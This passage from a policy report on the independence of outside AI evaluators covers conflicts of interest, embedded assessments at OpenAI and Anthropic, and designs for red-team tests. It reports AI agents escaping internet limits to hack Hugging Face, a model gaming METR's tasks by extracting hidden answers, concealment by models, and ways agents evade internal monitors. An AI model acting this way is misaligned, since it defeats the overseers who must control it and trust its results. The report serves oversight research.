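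| Transluce on mental health, which covered OpenAI's GPT-4o | Luke Hewitt, a co-author, had earlier consulted for OpenAI and contributed to GPT-4o's system card, its published safety report | The question doesn't cover past consulting |
| Goodfire on OpenAI, announced November 2026 | Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025 | Goodfire must disclose the stake if Anthropic still holds it, but can do the work |

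Bak-Coleman's source for the job talks is the disclosures in METR's own assessment. If he describes them correctly, METR told readers about the talks and also gave an accurate answer to a question that was too narrow. Disclosing the talks is much better than hiding them. But the METR team amounted to about two and a half full-time people, so a single evaluator could have greatly influenced the result. Readers would need to know what that person worked on, which METR's policy also directs staff to record.

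METR also disclosed Cunningham's background in its autumn 2025 progress report, which introduced him as a senior economist who had most recently been a data scientist at OpenAI. But someone reading the risk report six months later would have had to know to look there. A four-year look-back in the checklist would have shown them his previous job at OpenAI.

Hewitt's case is closer to the self-review problem in accounting, because he contributed to OpenAI's published account of the model he later helped evaluate. But he advised OpenAI on persuasion, and the evaluation was about mental health, so he was probably not judging his own work directly.

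Goodfire's conflict of interest could have the opposite effect and make its report unfairly harsh. If Anthropic still owns part of Goodfire, one of Goodfire's owners might benefit from a report that made OpenAI look bad. OpenAI may also worry about what Anthropic could learn through its investment. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire, and minority investors often have little. So the case illustrates a gap in the rule but doesn't show that anyone has exploited it.

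The American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology treat a guideline writer's link to a company as relevant if the company sells a competing product. A writer with such a link may join the discussion but not vote on the affected recommendations. An evaluator in job talks with Anthropic could likewise explain how training runs work without having a say in the report's conclusions.

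AEF-1's general duty to disclose relevant conflicts could easily cover job talks, a recent employer or a sister's shares, even where its narrower questions do not. But evaluators decide for themselves what is relevant, and a vague duty is easier to overlook than a direct question. Adding questions about the last four years and about job offers would take almost no effort.

The need for future access is a harder conflict to address, because disclosure can't remove it. Every evaluator that works by invitation has this conflict, so readers learn little from a checklist on which every such evaluator must answer yes. Donors' holdings are an intermediate case, because an evaluator could ask its largest donors about their stakes in AI companies but may not be able to find out what is in every pooled fund.

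None of the four cases shows that a tie changed a finding. Results on financial auditors, who work under closer supervision, are mixed and don't settle whether a tie did so in these cases.

### A small social world

Some ties between evaluators and AI companies would not appear in a register of shares and jobs. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts staff from AI labs. Gyges argues that if METR followed the rules for accountants, it would probably have to withdraw from assessing Anthropic, because accountants generally count as conflicted if they have lived with or dated the people they audit.

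Working inside a company can also make auditors less independent. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* cites Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. Chiodo warns that embedded auditors get a badge and a desk, go for drinks with the staff on Fridays, and find it hard to criticise people who have almost become friends. The law professor Lilian Edwards calls the set-up "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

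Few people with no ties to AI developers have the skills to evaluate their models, so it is hard to make evaluations more independent by hiring outsiders. Chiodo thinks an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team, because otherwise nobody can audit that role. Most people with experience of training the largest models got it at a handful of companies. Defenders of the evaluators point out that financial regulators also recruit from the banks they oversee, for the same reason.

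Evaluators would therefore lose a good deal of expertise if they were banned from hiring from developers, but less if new hires only had to wait before assessing their former employer. Cunningham, for instance, could have worked on METR's general research for a year or two before helping to assess OpenAI. A waiting period could also apply to evaluators moving to developers, since someone who hopes to join Anthropic next month has a stronger reason to be lenient than someone who couldn't join for a year.

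### Whether evaluations mainly serve the companies

Even an evaluator with no ties to a developer might help that developer more than hurt it. Some critics who worry about extinction from AI argue that an evaluation reduces danger only if someone has to act on a bad result, and that few rules require anyone to. Meanwhile, the company can tell the public that outsiders have tested its model. The critics also argue that evaluations reverse the burden of proof, because outsiders look for evidence that a model is dangerous when the company should have to prove that it is safe before going ahead.

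Gyges writes that presenting METR as a check on Anthropic looks like an attempt to evade oversight. In *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (2026), Aswad also questions whether Anthropic's approach will create meaningful oversight.

Compulsory audits can also have little effect. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than people. Its example is a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools. The law's scope appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behavior much.

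Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but writes in a personal capacity, raises a different worry in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), which is that companies don't make structured, standard claims about safety that anyone could verify or refute. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. Cotra thinks that auditors can be valuable, but that the science isn't yet advanced enough to support the way people talk about auditing. An auditor therefore has to rely heavily on judgement, which a wish to please can bias without anyone noticing.

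The main reply to the critics is that lawmakers find it easier to require a test that already exists. Once evaluators have methods and trained staff, a law only has to make a voluntary practice compulsory. The evaluators' defenders also credit them with helping to get existing AI laws passed. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that outside assessments could bring in a wider range of expertise and reduce conflicts of interest compared with purely internal ones.

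The strength of this answer depends on whether such laws are passed and what they require. If testing stays voluntary, the critics' account of who benefits will look more convincing each year. A law that required audits but no response to bad results would address only half of their objection.

Evaluators also do other work for developers. METR helps AI companies develop their safety policies and later assesses whether companies have kept their models within acceptable risk. Its help may well have improved the policies, but it also creates a possible self-review threat, since METR could end up judging a threshold it had helped a company choose.

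### What an independent audit means in law

Until recently, developers decided for themselves whether to have outside tests. Their industry association, the Frontier Model Forum, recommends third-party assessments "where appropriate". Three newer sets of rules have stronger provisions for outside assessment: the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, the Illinois law SB 315, and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

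The European code is voluntary, but developers can sign it to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under its Appendix 3.5, models that pose a systemic risk, meaning that they could cause large-scale harm, must be evaluated by qualified independent outsiders as well as by the developer's own staff. A developer may skip the outside evaluation if the model is at least as safe as a comparable one that has already met the code's conditions, or if it has searched early and still failed to appoint a qualified evaluator.

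The second exception leaves open to interpretation who is qualified and how hard a developer must look. The European AI Office held a workshop on these questions, and the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* presents its report on both qualifications and independence. The code's call for "appropriate" access is also vague, and could mean anything from a customer's view of the model to something close to an employee's.

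Under the AI Act, the Commission can evaluate a model or appoint independent experts to do so, so the developer doesn't choose the evaluator. The Act mentions access through the model's API and further technical means, including source code. According to the Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, a draft Commission rule is much more specific and would include the model's weights, the infrastructure that runs it, and every level of access that the developer's employees have.

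The law firm Morrison Foerster reported in July 2026 that Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. The European code instead ties outside evaluation to particular models. A yearly audit could reveal that a company is neglecting its safety procedures between releases, but a model might be in use for months before the auditor arrived.

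The White House Accord is a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed in September 2026. As Anthropic describes it, they pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators, whose jobs can be quite different. An auditor might check whether Larkfield followed its own safety procedures, while an evaluator like Tern would attack the assistant to see whether the safeguards hold. Larkfield could keep such a pledge by hiring only an auditor.

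Reuters reported on December 3 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, by January 31, 2027, so the companies can't yet know exactly what expertise the auditors will need.

In the Fortune article *Schellman CEO*, Avani Desai (2026) alleges a "giant loophole" in the deal and asks who audits the AI auditors. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance and would probably gain if accreditation were required. But her question is fair, since Krywko reports that no standard yet exists for a rigorous audit of such models.

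In the meantime, companies can apply their own definitions. Anthropic holds that evaluators should not own equity in the company they evaluate, or depend on it financially or operationally. METR takes no money from Anthropic, but it uses free tokens from AI companies and can't assess Anthropic's internal systems without Anthropic's permission. METR could count as operationally dependent under a strict reading of the term, but that reading would exclude almost every evaluator that works inside a company by invitation.

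Under two proposals, AI developers would no longer control the funding of their own evaluations. A plan published by Tech Policy Press would have AI companies pay into a shared fund for assessments, partly because philanthropic funding is too small and unpredictable. The plan is modeled on the TÜV, the German inspection bodies that began by checking steam boilers. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) calls for a body to accredit and fund evaluators, arguing that safety claims currently rest entirely on companies' own tests or on assessors the companies select.

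Either scheme would resemble the central fund in Gujarat, except that the factories there could not turn an auditor away. If Larkfield could still refuse to admit Tern, Tern would have a secure income but the same reason as before to worry about being invited back.

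## Who controls access and publication when evaluators work inside a lab

A developer that gives an evaluator access can still decide which systems the evaluator examines, which employees it may question and how much of its evidence becomes public. Even an honest evaluator with no financial tie to the developer could therefore give readers the wrong impression. This problem is most serious in embedded assessments, which AI companies began to host only in 2026.

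### From the first pilots to the November agreements

METR carried out the first embedded assessment in March 2026, when it tested internal monitoring at Anthropic. According to Charnock and colleagues, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the monitoring system.

In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing internally got around the limits on their internet access and hacked Hugging Face, coordinating the attack over several days on an unauthorised message board. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating what the agents had done, and published the results as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Charnock and colleagues note that the investigators could not query the model involved or directly inspect the relevant infrastructure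 data. The investigators also had so much material that they handed a substantial part of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

beSpacific (2026), which reposted the opening under the same title, quotes METR's statement that OpenAI redacted nothing else important to the conclusions, except where the text says so. The investigation did not cover OpenAI's own inquiry or its planned repairs, so it could not tell readers whether the company had responded well.

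In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators on an ongoing basis. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then promised "employee-like access" on September 12. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft signalled general support.

On September 18, the AI Evaluator Forum published its open letter, which sets five conditions for credible embedded evaluation:

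1. Evaluators are meaningfully independent, disclose their conflicts of interest and keep full editorial control.
2. Companies admit several organisations with different expertise, and let them publish their disagreements with each other and with the company's staff.
3. Evaluators can describe their methods, findings, access and terms, and can speak to the company's board without a filter. Companies may redact reports only for a limited time, and only to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety.
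4. Companies do not retaliate, including through lawsuits, against evaluators whose conclusions are unflattering.
5. Evaluators get the same access as highly privileged employees, apart from data that belongs to customers and other third parties. This includes candid one-to-one conversations with staff.

Four days later, OpenAI said it wanted outside assessors to examine its *safety cases*, structured arguments that it adequately manages the risks of some activity (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). Assessors would check whether the evidence supports a case and whether staff kept to its conditions. Developers would get time before publication to fix the problems assessors found, and could request redactions.

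OpenAI announced its first agreements on November 16 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. They are with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models.

### What METR could publish about GPT-5.6 Sol

Outside evaluators had already been publishing reports on OpenAI's models under stricter terms. The contract excerpts that OpenAI released in 2025 required written approval before publication, and one also classed the contract's terms as confidential. An evaluator bound by that clause could not tell readers what it had agreed to leave out. Another excerpt let researchers publish results from model versions that were already publicly available.

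In 2026, METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a standard non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI gave it the finished model, a version without the usual safeguards, the model's raw written reasoning and answers to a questionnaire. In return, OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve METR's post. METR had an informal understanding that they would check only for confidential material and intellectual property. METR says the review did not change its conclusions or tone. But OpenAI would have had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore told readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

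That right mattered because METR's own measurement had largely failed. METR had tried to estimate the model's *time horizon*, the length of software task, in hours of human work, at which the model succeeds half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on METR's tasks more often than any public model METR had tested in the same way, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the answer. The estimate was 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and over 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. Leaving out the cheating attempts gave 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours.

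METR considered none of these figures robust. Its conclusion that the model could not fully automate AI research relied instead on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other test scores OpenAI had shared. Where those scores were not public, OpenAI could have blocked the conclusion they supported.

METR was also reassured that OpenAI had caught and reported cheating and concealment by the model, since a company that notices such behaviour would probably notice worse. However, a later model with a cleaner record might have become honest or might just have learned to avoid the monitors. METR wrote that a traditional pre-release test cannot determine which, because that requires deep access to internal systems, and this is an argument for embedding evaluators inside labs.

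### The terms for the four evaluators

The four evaluators have quite different jobs under their agreements. The table draws on the evaluators' announcements and on OpenAI's, which *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length.

| Evaluator | Subject | Access | Who sets the questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected released and unreleased models, versions from training, training data, monitoring systems, some researchers | The plan names four claims for Apollo Research to assess |
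| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking (scoring well in unintended ways) | A handful of models, including at least one that only OpenAI's staff use; raw reasoning; selected tests; past transcripts; safety cases | The review centres on OpenAI's tests, but Transluce may also run some of its own |
| METR, first phase | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, including failures that existing tests may have missed | Versions from that run, transcripts from training and testing, monitoring records | METR, within that run and the agreed access |
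| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging training runs by analysing model internals | Model internals, through Goodfire's own software | The work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

OpenAI has also agreed in outline to a second METR assessment, of its monitoring.

Goodfire's job is closest to what the Frontier Model Forum calls supplementation. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to fix problems, but Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also relays a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

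Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explain the conditions on the two organisations' work.

| Term | Apollo Research | Transluce |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Four months | Six weeks from early December 2026 |
| Staff | Six people | People whom OpenAI has reviewed and approved |
| Payment | Its general policy is to ask for a fair market price | None, but OpenAI covers computing and provides devices and workspace |
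| Redaction | OpenAI may request it for confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI may request it for intellectual property and other non-public information |
| May not publish | Information from conversations with employees, unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo Research establishes it independently | Results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
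| May tell readers | How redactions affect the conclusions, and whether OpenAI declined an attestation | What access it requested and OpenAI declined, and whether restrictions affected its conclusions |
| Disputes | OpenAI's protocols include a procedure for resolving disputes | First OpenAI's contact person, then its executives and the Safety and Security Committee |

The Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, will also receive Transluce's complete, unredacted findings. OpenAI's protocols for embedded assessments provide for conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods.

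OpenAI can screen Transluce's staff for problems with security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These are ordinary reasons to keep someone out of a workplace with trade secrets. But a developer could also use such screening to exclude a well-known critic, and an evaluator that expects this might not propose the critic.

### How the terms could distort an honest report

Suppose Larkfield invites Tern to work in its offices and review 1,000 transcripts of its AI agents. Larkfield withholds 100 of them because they concern an unreleased product. Tern finds misbehaviour in 9 of the other 900, a rate of 1%. If the agents on the unreleased product had more freedom and misbehaved in 11 of the 100 withheld transcripts, the rate across all 1,000 is 2%. Larkfield may not have known that the withheld transcripts were worse.

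Readers can correct for this only if they know about the refusal. If Larkfield withholds a share w of the transcripts and Tern finds a rate r in the rest, the overall rate must lie between

(1 − w) × r and (1 − w) × r + w.

In this case, the range is 0.9% to 10.9%. It is as wide as the share of transcripts withheld, so withholding even a modest share can make a reassuring figure nearly meaningless. Tern could narrow the range if it had good reason to think the withheld transcripts resembled the others, but it would have to take Larkfield's word for that.

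A redaction works differently because Tern has seen the evidence but its readers haven't. If Tern reports that Larkfield's monitor misses a certain kind of sabotage and Larkfield removes the example, the finding stays in the report but outsiders can't check it. This probably weakens alarming findings more than reassuring ones, because a reassuring conclusion often rests on hundreds of routine results that reveal little confidential information, while an alarming one may depend on a single transcript full of internal code. The redactions in METR's November assessment of Anthropic caused this problem.

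The ban on publishing results about internal models can mislead the public even when a company acts responsibly. Suppose Larkfield builds ten models in a year, and Tern finds serious deception in three of them. Larkfield releases six of the other seven and, by mistake, one of the deceptive ones. Tern's public reports can cover only the seven released models, of which one, or 14%, is deceptive. Across all ten the figure is 30%. By cautiously holding back two deceptive models, Larkfield has made its record look better, although its staff may still be using them. Embedded assessment was supposed to examine this kind of internal use. In Transluce's case, the Safety and Security Committee will at least see the missing results, but the public won't.

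A developer that helps write the claims an evaluator tests also influences which risks the evaluator does not examine. Apollo Research will assess four broad claims: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not elicit it, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. METR can set its own priorities, but only within one training run, and a company's staff may well have watched its largest run most closely.

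Working on the developer's premises can also reveal an evaluator's methods. Transluce will use devices and infrastructure that OpenAI provides, and can bring some of its own tests. OpenAI may not intend to study those tests, but if it can see them, a good score on them in a later assessment would mean less. This could affect the fuller assessment that Transluce and OpenAI plan for early 2027.

### Attestations and reported refusals

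Apollo Research calls the right to explain its conditions and limitations "meta-transparency". This right is the biggest change from the 2025 contract that made its own terms confidential.

Its effect is easiest to see in the rule about conversations with employees. Imagine that an engineer at Larkfield mentions over lunch that the safety team switched off a monitor for two weeks. Under terms like Apollo Research's, Tern could not simply publish this. It would have three ways to proceed:

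- Tern asks Larkfield for an attestation, a formal statement that the engineer's account is correct. If Larkfield gives one, Tern may publish the fact.
- Tern finds the two-week gap in the monitoring records itself. It may then publish the fact without Larkfield's agreement.
- Larkfield declines to attest and Tern can't find the records. Tern may then report that Larkfield declined, and explain how this limits its conclusions.

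The rule has a sensible purpose, since a remark over lunch may be wrong or out of date and an attestation makes the company answerable for the facts. But if Larkfield declines to attest, readers can't tell whether the engineer was mistaken, the information was secret or the company was embarrassed. Tern's statement puts more pressure on Larkfield if Tern can name the subject, such as gaps in monitoring. Readers would then ask why Larkfield won't confirm that its monitor was running, which would give Larkfield a reason to do so if it could.

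Under the rule, an evaluator will seldom need an attestation if it can check most of what staff tell it against records. If it has few records, it will need the developer's agreement for nearly everything it learns from them.

Transluce's right to report refusals helps with a different problem: OpenAI decides whether to grant more access. Transluce may ask for it during the six weeks, and will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected the conclusions. In the transcript example, this would let readers replace the misleading 1% with the range from 0.9% to 10.9%. It also gives OpenAI a stronger reason not to refuse unreasonably, because the refusal will be public.

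But an evaluator can only ask for things it knows exist. Tern would never request the records of a project nobody had mentioned, so its list of refusals could be empty even if Larkfield had withheld something important. Evaluators usually learn of such things by talking with staff. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that employees help outside researchers find their blind spots.

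Charnock and colleagues would go further than either of these rights. They want developers to grant any additional request unless they have a specific reason to refuse, which they would share with the evaluator. They also want the evaluator to say whether each redaction is material to its conclusions.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Employees may hesitate to talk to evaluators, with or without an attestation rule. In 2026, OpenAI dismissed researchers for allegedly sharing information with METR, an outside organisation. Koch (2026), who helps AI whistleblowers speak out, argues in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that the firings expose the risks of self-policing.

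Both accounts could be true, because a company can have the right to enforce confidentiality while its staff have no safe way to report a danger. Whether these dismissals were fair depends on what the researchers shared and what they were allowed to share, and the allegation alone doesn't establish either.

Whoever was right, employees who have seen colleagues lose their jobs over contact with METR may have a reason to say less to evaluators, even in approved interviews. The attestation rule could add to this worry. To get a formal statement from Larkfield, Tern has to tell Larkfield what it has heard, and if only five people knew about the monitor, Larkfield could probably guess which of them talked. The open letter's protection against retaliation does not mention employees who speak to evaluators.

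### Whether the agreements meet the pledge

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the main complaint, that OpenAI promised employee-like access and then offered much less. Von Arx says that the evaluators' access is very narrow, that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo Research may talk freely only to employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches its team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive.

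OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work with outside assessors, says OpenAI is giving them deep access to the tools and models that matter most for assessing safety claims. Evaluators can also ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list.

The evaluators largely agree with the critics on the facts. Transluce writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's. In September, Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that meaningful testing requires access equivalent to an employee's. Seven weeks later, Apollo Research accepted a pilot with "scoped rules of access". Its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) had warned that such work might achieve little if evaluators lacked access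 or resources, or if their findings had little influence on decisions. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), researchers at Nightingale now think the limits could prevent Apollo Research from reaching a definitive finding.

Mowshowitz is glad that the programme exists, since OpenAI didn't have to start it, and thinks the four evaluators are good choices. But he concludes that it does not meet Altman's pledge. He notes that OpenAI doesn't mention the pledge and instead presents the agreements as fulfilling its White House Accord commitments, which are weaker than the pledge. He hopes the pilot will lead to something better. He also reports that former OpenAI safety researchers find the conditions unacceptable.

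Developers have real reasons for caution. Charnock and colleagues accept that on-site evaluators will probably come across more secrets than remote ones, sometimes by accident, and that developers may fear legal trouble or reputational damage. METR has good reason to resent OpenAI's review, but still calls it very reasonable for a developer to check reports for sensitive intellectual property. Even the open letter allows redactions for security and trade secrets.

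However, these reasons justify some of the restrictions better than others. Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers supervise evaluators, keep them away from unrelated work, vet them, limit what they take off site and require a waiting period before they join a competitor. These measures mainly limit how information spreads after an evaluator has seen it. A developer that uses them has less need to stop an approved evaluator from reading relevant messages in the developer's own offices. Slack is harder because the same channels may include unrelated research and personal matters, but OpenAI could give evaluators access to only the channels where staff discuss safety.

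Transluce's agreement also allows redaction of "non-public information", which is much broader than security requires. It covers almost everything an embedded evaluator learns, including whether a safeguard works. The open letter would allow redactions only to protect a short list of critical interests. Apollo Research's terms fall somewhere in between, since OpenAI may not request a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. That protects Apollo Research only if someone can tell whether OpenAI objects to a finding because it is unfavourable or because it is confidential, and unfavourable findings about unreleased models are often confidential too.

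Security is an even weaker reason to withhold every result about internal models. A competitor who learned only that an unreleased model tried to deceive its users in 8% of tests would learn little about how to build it. OpenAI could answer that even the existence or rough ability of an unreleased model is commercially valuable, but a delay of a few months would protect most of that value. The open letter likewise sets a time limit on redaction.

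There is some evidence that OpenAI lets unflattering results out. METR reported in October that two researchers had spent three weeks testing the company's internal monitoring and had found several ways for an agent to avoid it. They also found that OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement-learning runs when the work began. OpenAI has since extended monitoring to every such run for its most capable models. The company allowed both the test and the criticism, but outsiders cannot tell how much other bad news it has kept back.

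When an evaluator and OpenAI disagree, the final decision stays within OpenAI's own structure. Transluce can take a dispute to the Safety and Security Committee, directly if the ordinary route fails. This is better than having only a contact person to complain to, and it roughly meets the open letter's demand for access to the board, but the committee belongs to the foundation that oversees the company. American law already provides for on-site inspection of nuclear plants, banks and meat producers, so inspectors there do not need an invitation. Charnock and colleagues want serious concerns to go to a government body eventually, if a company's own oversight fails to address them.

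### Anthropic's programme

Anthropic was the first to make the pledge. Amodei promised an ongoing arrangement, whereas OpenAI's agreement with Apollo Research lasts four months and its agreement with Transluce lasts six weeks. METR, one of the three evaluators that Anthropic has named, published its assessment of the company in November. NPR credits it with raising concern about how close the leading companies are to letting AI build more powerful AI by itself.

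That assessment went well beyond the March pilot, but readers learned how much Anthropic had redacted only because METR was free to tell them. Anthropic's programme therefore depends on the same partial remedy as OpenAI's.

Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessment, with a detailed public report at least once a quarter and a published reply in which the developer states which recommendations it will adopt. If Anthropic's evaluators kept to that schedule, the next report would be due by early February 2027.

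## Test designs that combine collaboration with independent measurement

Better contract terms would let Tern report its findings more freely, but they wouldn't stop Larkfield from preparing for Tern's attacks. To benefit from working together and still learn how the assistant would fare against unfamiliar attackers, Larkfield and Tern have to repair the safeguards at one stage of the test and measure them at another.

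### A test in five stages

Suppose Tern writes 600 attacks and draws lots to pick 400 that it will share. The other 200 form a sealed set. The test then has five stages:

1. **Collaborate.** Larkfield and Tern study the 400 shared attacks together, and Larkfield repairs its safeguards. Larkfield doesn't see the sealed attacks or get any results on them.
2. **Freeze.** Larkfield stops changing the defence.
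3. **Measure.** Tern runs all 600 attacks once against the frozen defence.
4. **Adapt.** Attackers who have never worked with Larkfield learn how the defence works and spend several weeks designing new attacks on it. The defence stays frozen.
5. **Disclose and repair.** Tern publishes the results and gives Larkfield every attack, including the sealed ones. Larkfield repairs what it can.

At the third stage, 8 of the 400 shared attacks succeed (2%), and so do 24 of the 200 sealed ones (12%). The gap is 10 percentage points, with a standard error of

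√(0.02 × 0.98 / 400 + 0.12 × 0.88 / 200) ≈ 0.024.

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so the true gap is probably between about 5 and 15 points. That gap is the advantage Larkfield gained from having seen the attacks. If Larkfield published only the 2% figure, readers would think unfamiliar attacks of Tern's kind succeed one-sixth as often as they do.

The months of joint work may still have helped a great deal. To measure this, Larkfield can keep a copy of the original assistant, and Tern can attack both versions at the third stage. If 30% of the attacks in each set succeed against the original, the repairs lowered the success rate by 28 percentage points on the shared set and 18 on the sealed set, so almost two-thirds of the improvement carried over to attacks Larkfield had never seen.

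But the 12% was measured on the frozen version, and Larkfield will want to release the repaired one. It can't rerun the sealed attacks to test the repairs, because by then it has seen them. Tern could hold back half of the sealed set for a second measurement, but with only 100 attacks, a rate of 12% has a margin of error of more than 6 percentage points either way. Otherwise, Tern has to write new attacks, or the report has to state that nobody has measured the released version.

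A freeze also needs an exception for emergencies. If the assistant is already in public use and Tern finds an attack that could do serious harm, Larkfield should fix the weakness immediately, even though the fix will spoil part of the measurement.

### Why Tern should draw lots

Drawing lots to decide which attacks Tern shares and which it seals makes the two sets equally difficult on average, and the interval allows for the differences that chance still produces. If Tern instead shared the attacks it wrote first and sealed the later ones, the sealed attacks might be better because its staff would have learned from their early attempts. If 20% of the early attacks and 30% of the late ones worked before any repairs, their success rates would differ by 10 points even if Larkfield had learned nothing from the shared attacks. Tern could also make Larkfield look good, perhaps without meaning to,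 by sealing its weaker attacks.

The interval is also valid only if each attack succeeds or fails independently, and attacks built from the same template don't. Suppose the 600 attacks come from 60 templates, with ten attacks each, and the attacks from one template nearly always all succeed or all fail. If Tern picks whole templates at random for the sealed set, that set amounts to about 20 independent tests. The 95% interval for the gap then runs from about −5 to 25 points, so a gap of 10 points could easily be luck.

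Templates also affect what the sealed set measures. If Tern assigns attacks to the shared and sealed sets individually at random, most sealed attacks will closely resemble shared ones, so an assistant that has learned to block the shared templates will do well. Tern can test whether the repairs work more broadly by keeping some templates out of the shared set entirely. If 5 of the 24 successes came from 100 attacks that used shared templates and 19 came from 100 that used unfamiliar ones, Larkfield's repairs would have generalised quite well to new attacks using the shared templates, but much less well to attacks using other templates.

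### Why new attackers follow the sealed set

Tern wrote the sealed attacks before Larkfield finished the defence, so the 12% doesn't measure how well an attacker would do after studying the final version. Any fixed attack set has this limitation. The 12% also reflects the habits of one team.

At the fourth stage, the new attackers might succeed at least once on 18 of the 40 criminal requests, or 45%. This is a share of requests, while the 12% is a share of attacks, so the difference between them doesn't measure how much adapting helped. The report should give both figures, along with the attackers' hours and what they knew about the defence.

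If the new attackers fail, it may be because they are weak. Larkfield can check for this by planting a weakness in a copy of the assistant and seeing whether the attackers find it. Zhang and colleagues checked an attack on image classifiers in a similar way.

The sealed measurement should come first because the new attackers could discover something alarming enough to force Larkfield to end the freeze. Running the sealed attacks also exposes them to whoever owns the servers. This is harmless for a single final measurement, but it is a problem if Tern wants to reuse the attacks on another company's model. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) explores cryptographic and hardware methods that could keep an evaluator's material private from the model's owner.

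### Secret attacks on European banks

European financial regulators already separate measurement from joint repair. Under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 17, 2025, hired attackers imitate real criminals and try to break into selected financial firms. Firms can meet DORA's requirements for these tests by following the ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025), which describes the tests in detail.

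Only a small control team at the firm knows about the test, so the people defending the firm's systems are unaware of it. The attackers work closely with the control team, meeting it and a test manager from the authorities at least once a week. An outside company also has to research which criminals might target the firm and how.

The control team may describe internal systems to the attackers at the start, because a real criminal with more time and fewer scruples could have found out the same things. If the attackers get stuck, the team can give them a "leg-up", such as access to the internal network, to let them test defences further in. The test manager must approve each leg-up, and the attackers list them in their report. Larkfield could copy this by appointing a few people who brief Tern and have no part in building the safeguards.

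Afterwards, the attackers have four weeks to report what they did. The defenders then write their own report, matching what they noticed to the attackers' actions, and the two sides replay the attack. They also hold a purple-team exercise, which the 2025 update made mandatory (Regulation Tomorrow, *Eurosystem updates TIBER-EU framework to align with DORA*, 2025). The test manager can refuse to certify the test if its secrecy was compromised.

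The framework discourages firms from using their own staff as attackers, partly because staff already know what the firm can detect. Internal testers need the test manager's approval, must have worked for the firm for at least a year, and can't belong to the team that responds to incidents. A firm that uses internal testers for two tests in a row must use outsiders for the next. Tests are normally three years apart, so a firm could still go nine years between outside teams. The largest banks, which the ECB supervises directly, can't use internal testers.

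The security company Securify says in *The CISO's guide to Threat-Led Penetration Testing* that the whole process takes about nine months, and the ECB says the tests are held three years apart because of the resources and cost involved. Outsiders can't easily judge whether this is worth it, because the tests don't end in a pass or a fail and firms must restrict access to the detailed reports. The public therefore can't see whether a firm did better after its repairs.

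Larkfield might replace its model several times in nine months, so it would need a much shorter version. Secrecy would also be less useful to it in one respect, because advance notice of a test doesn't make a filter more alert. Notice could still make the staff who review suspicious accounts more alert, and a model that recognises a test could change its behaviour.

### What later attackers found at Anthropic

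Anthropic has tested successive versions of one defence, Constitutional Classifiers, against different groups of attackers. These classifiers are filters that check what users type and what the model answers. Anthropic trains them on examples that a language model writes from a list of rules about permitted and restricted content.

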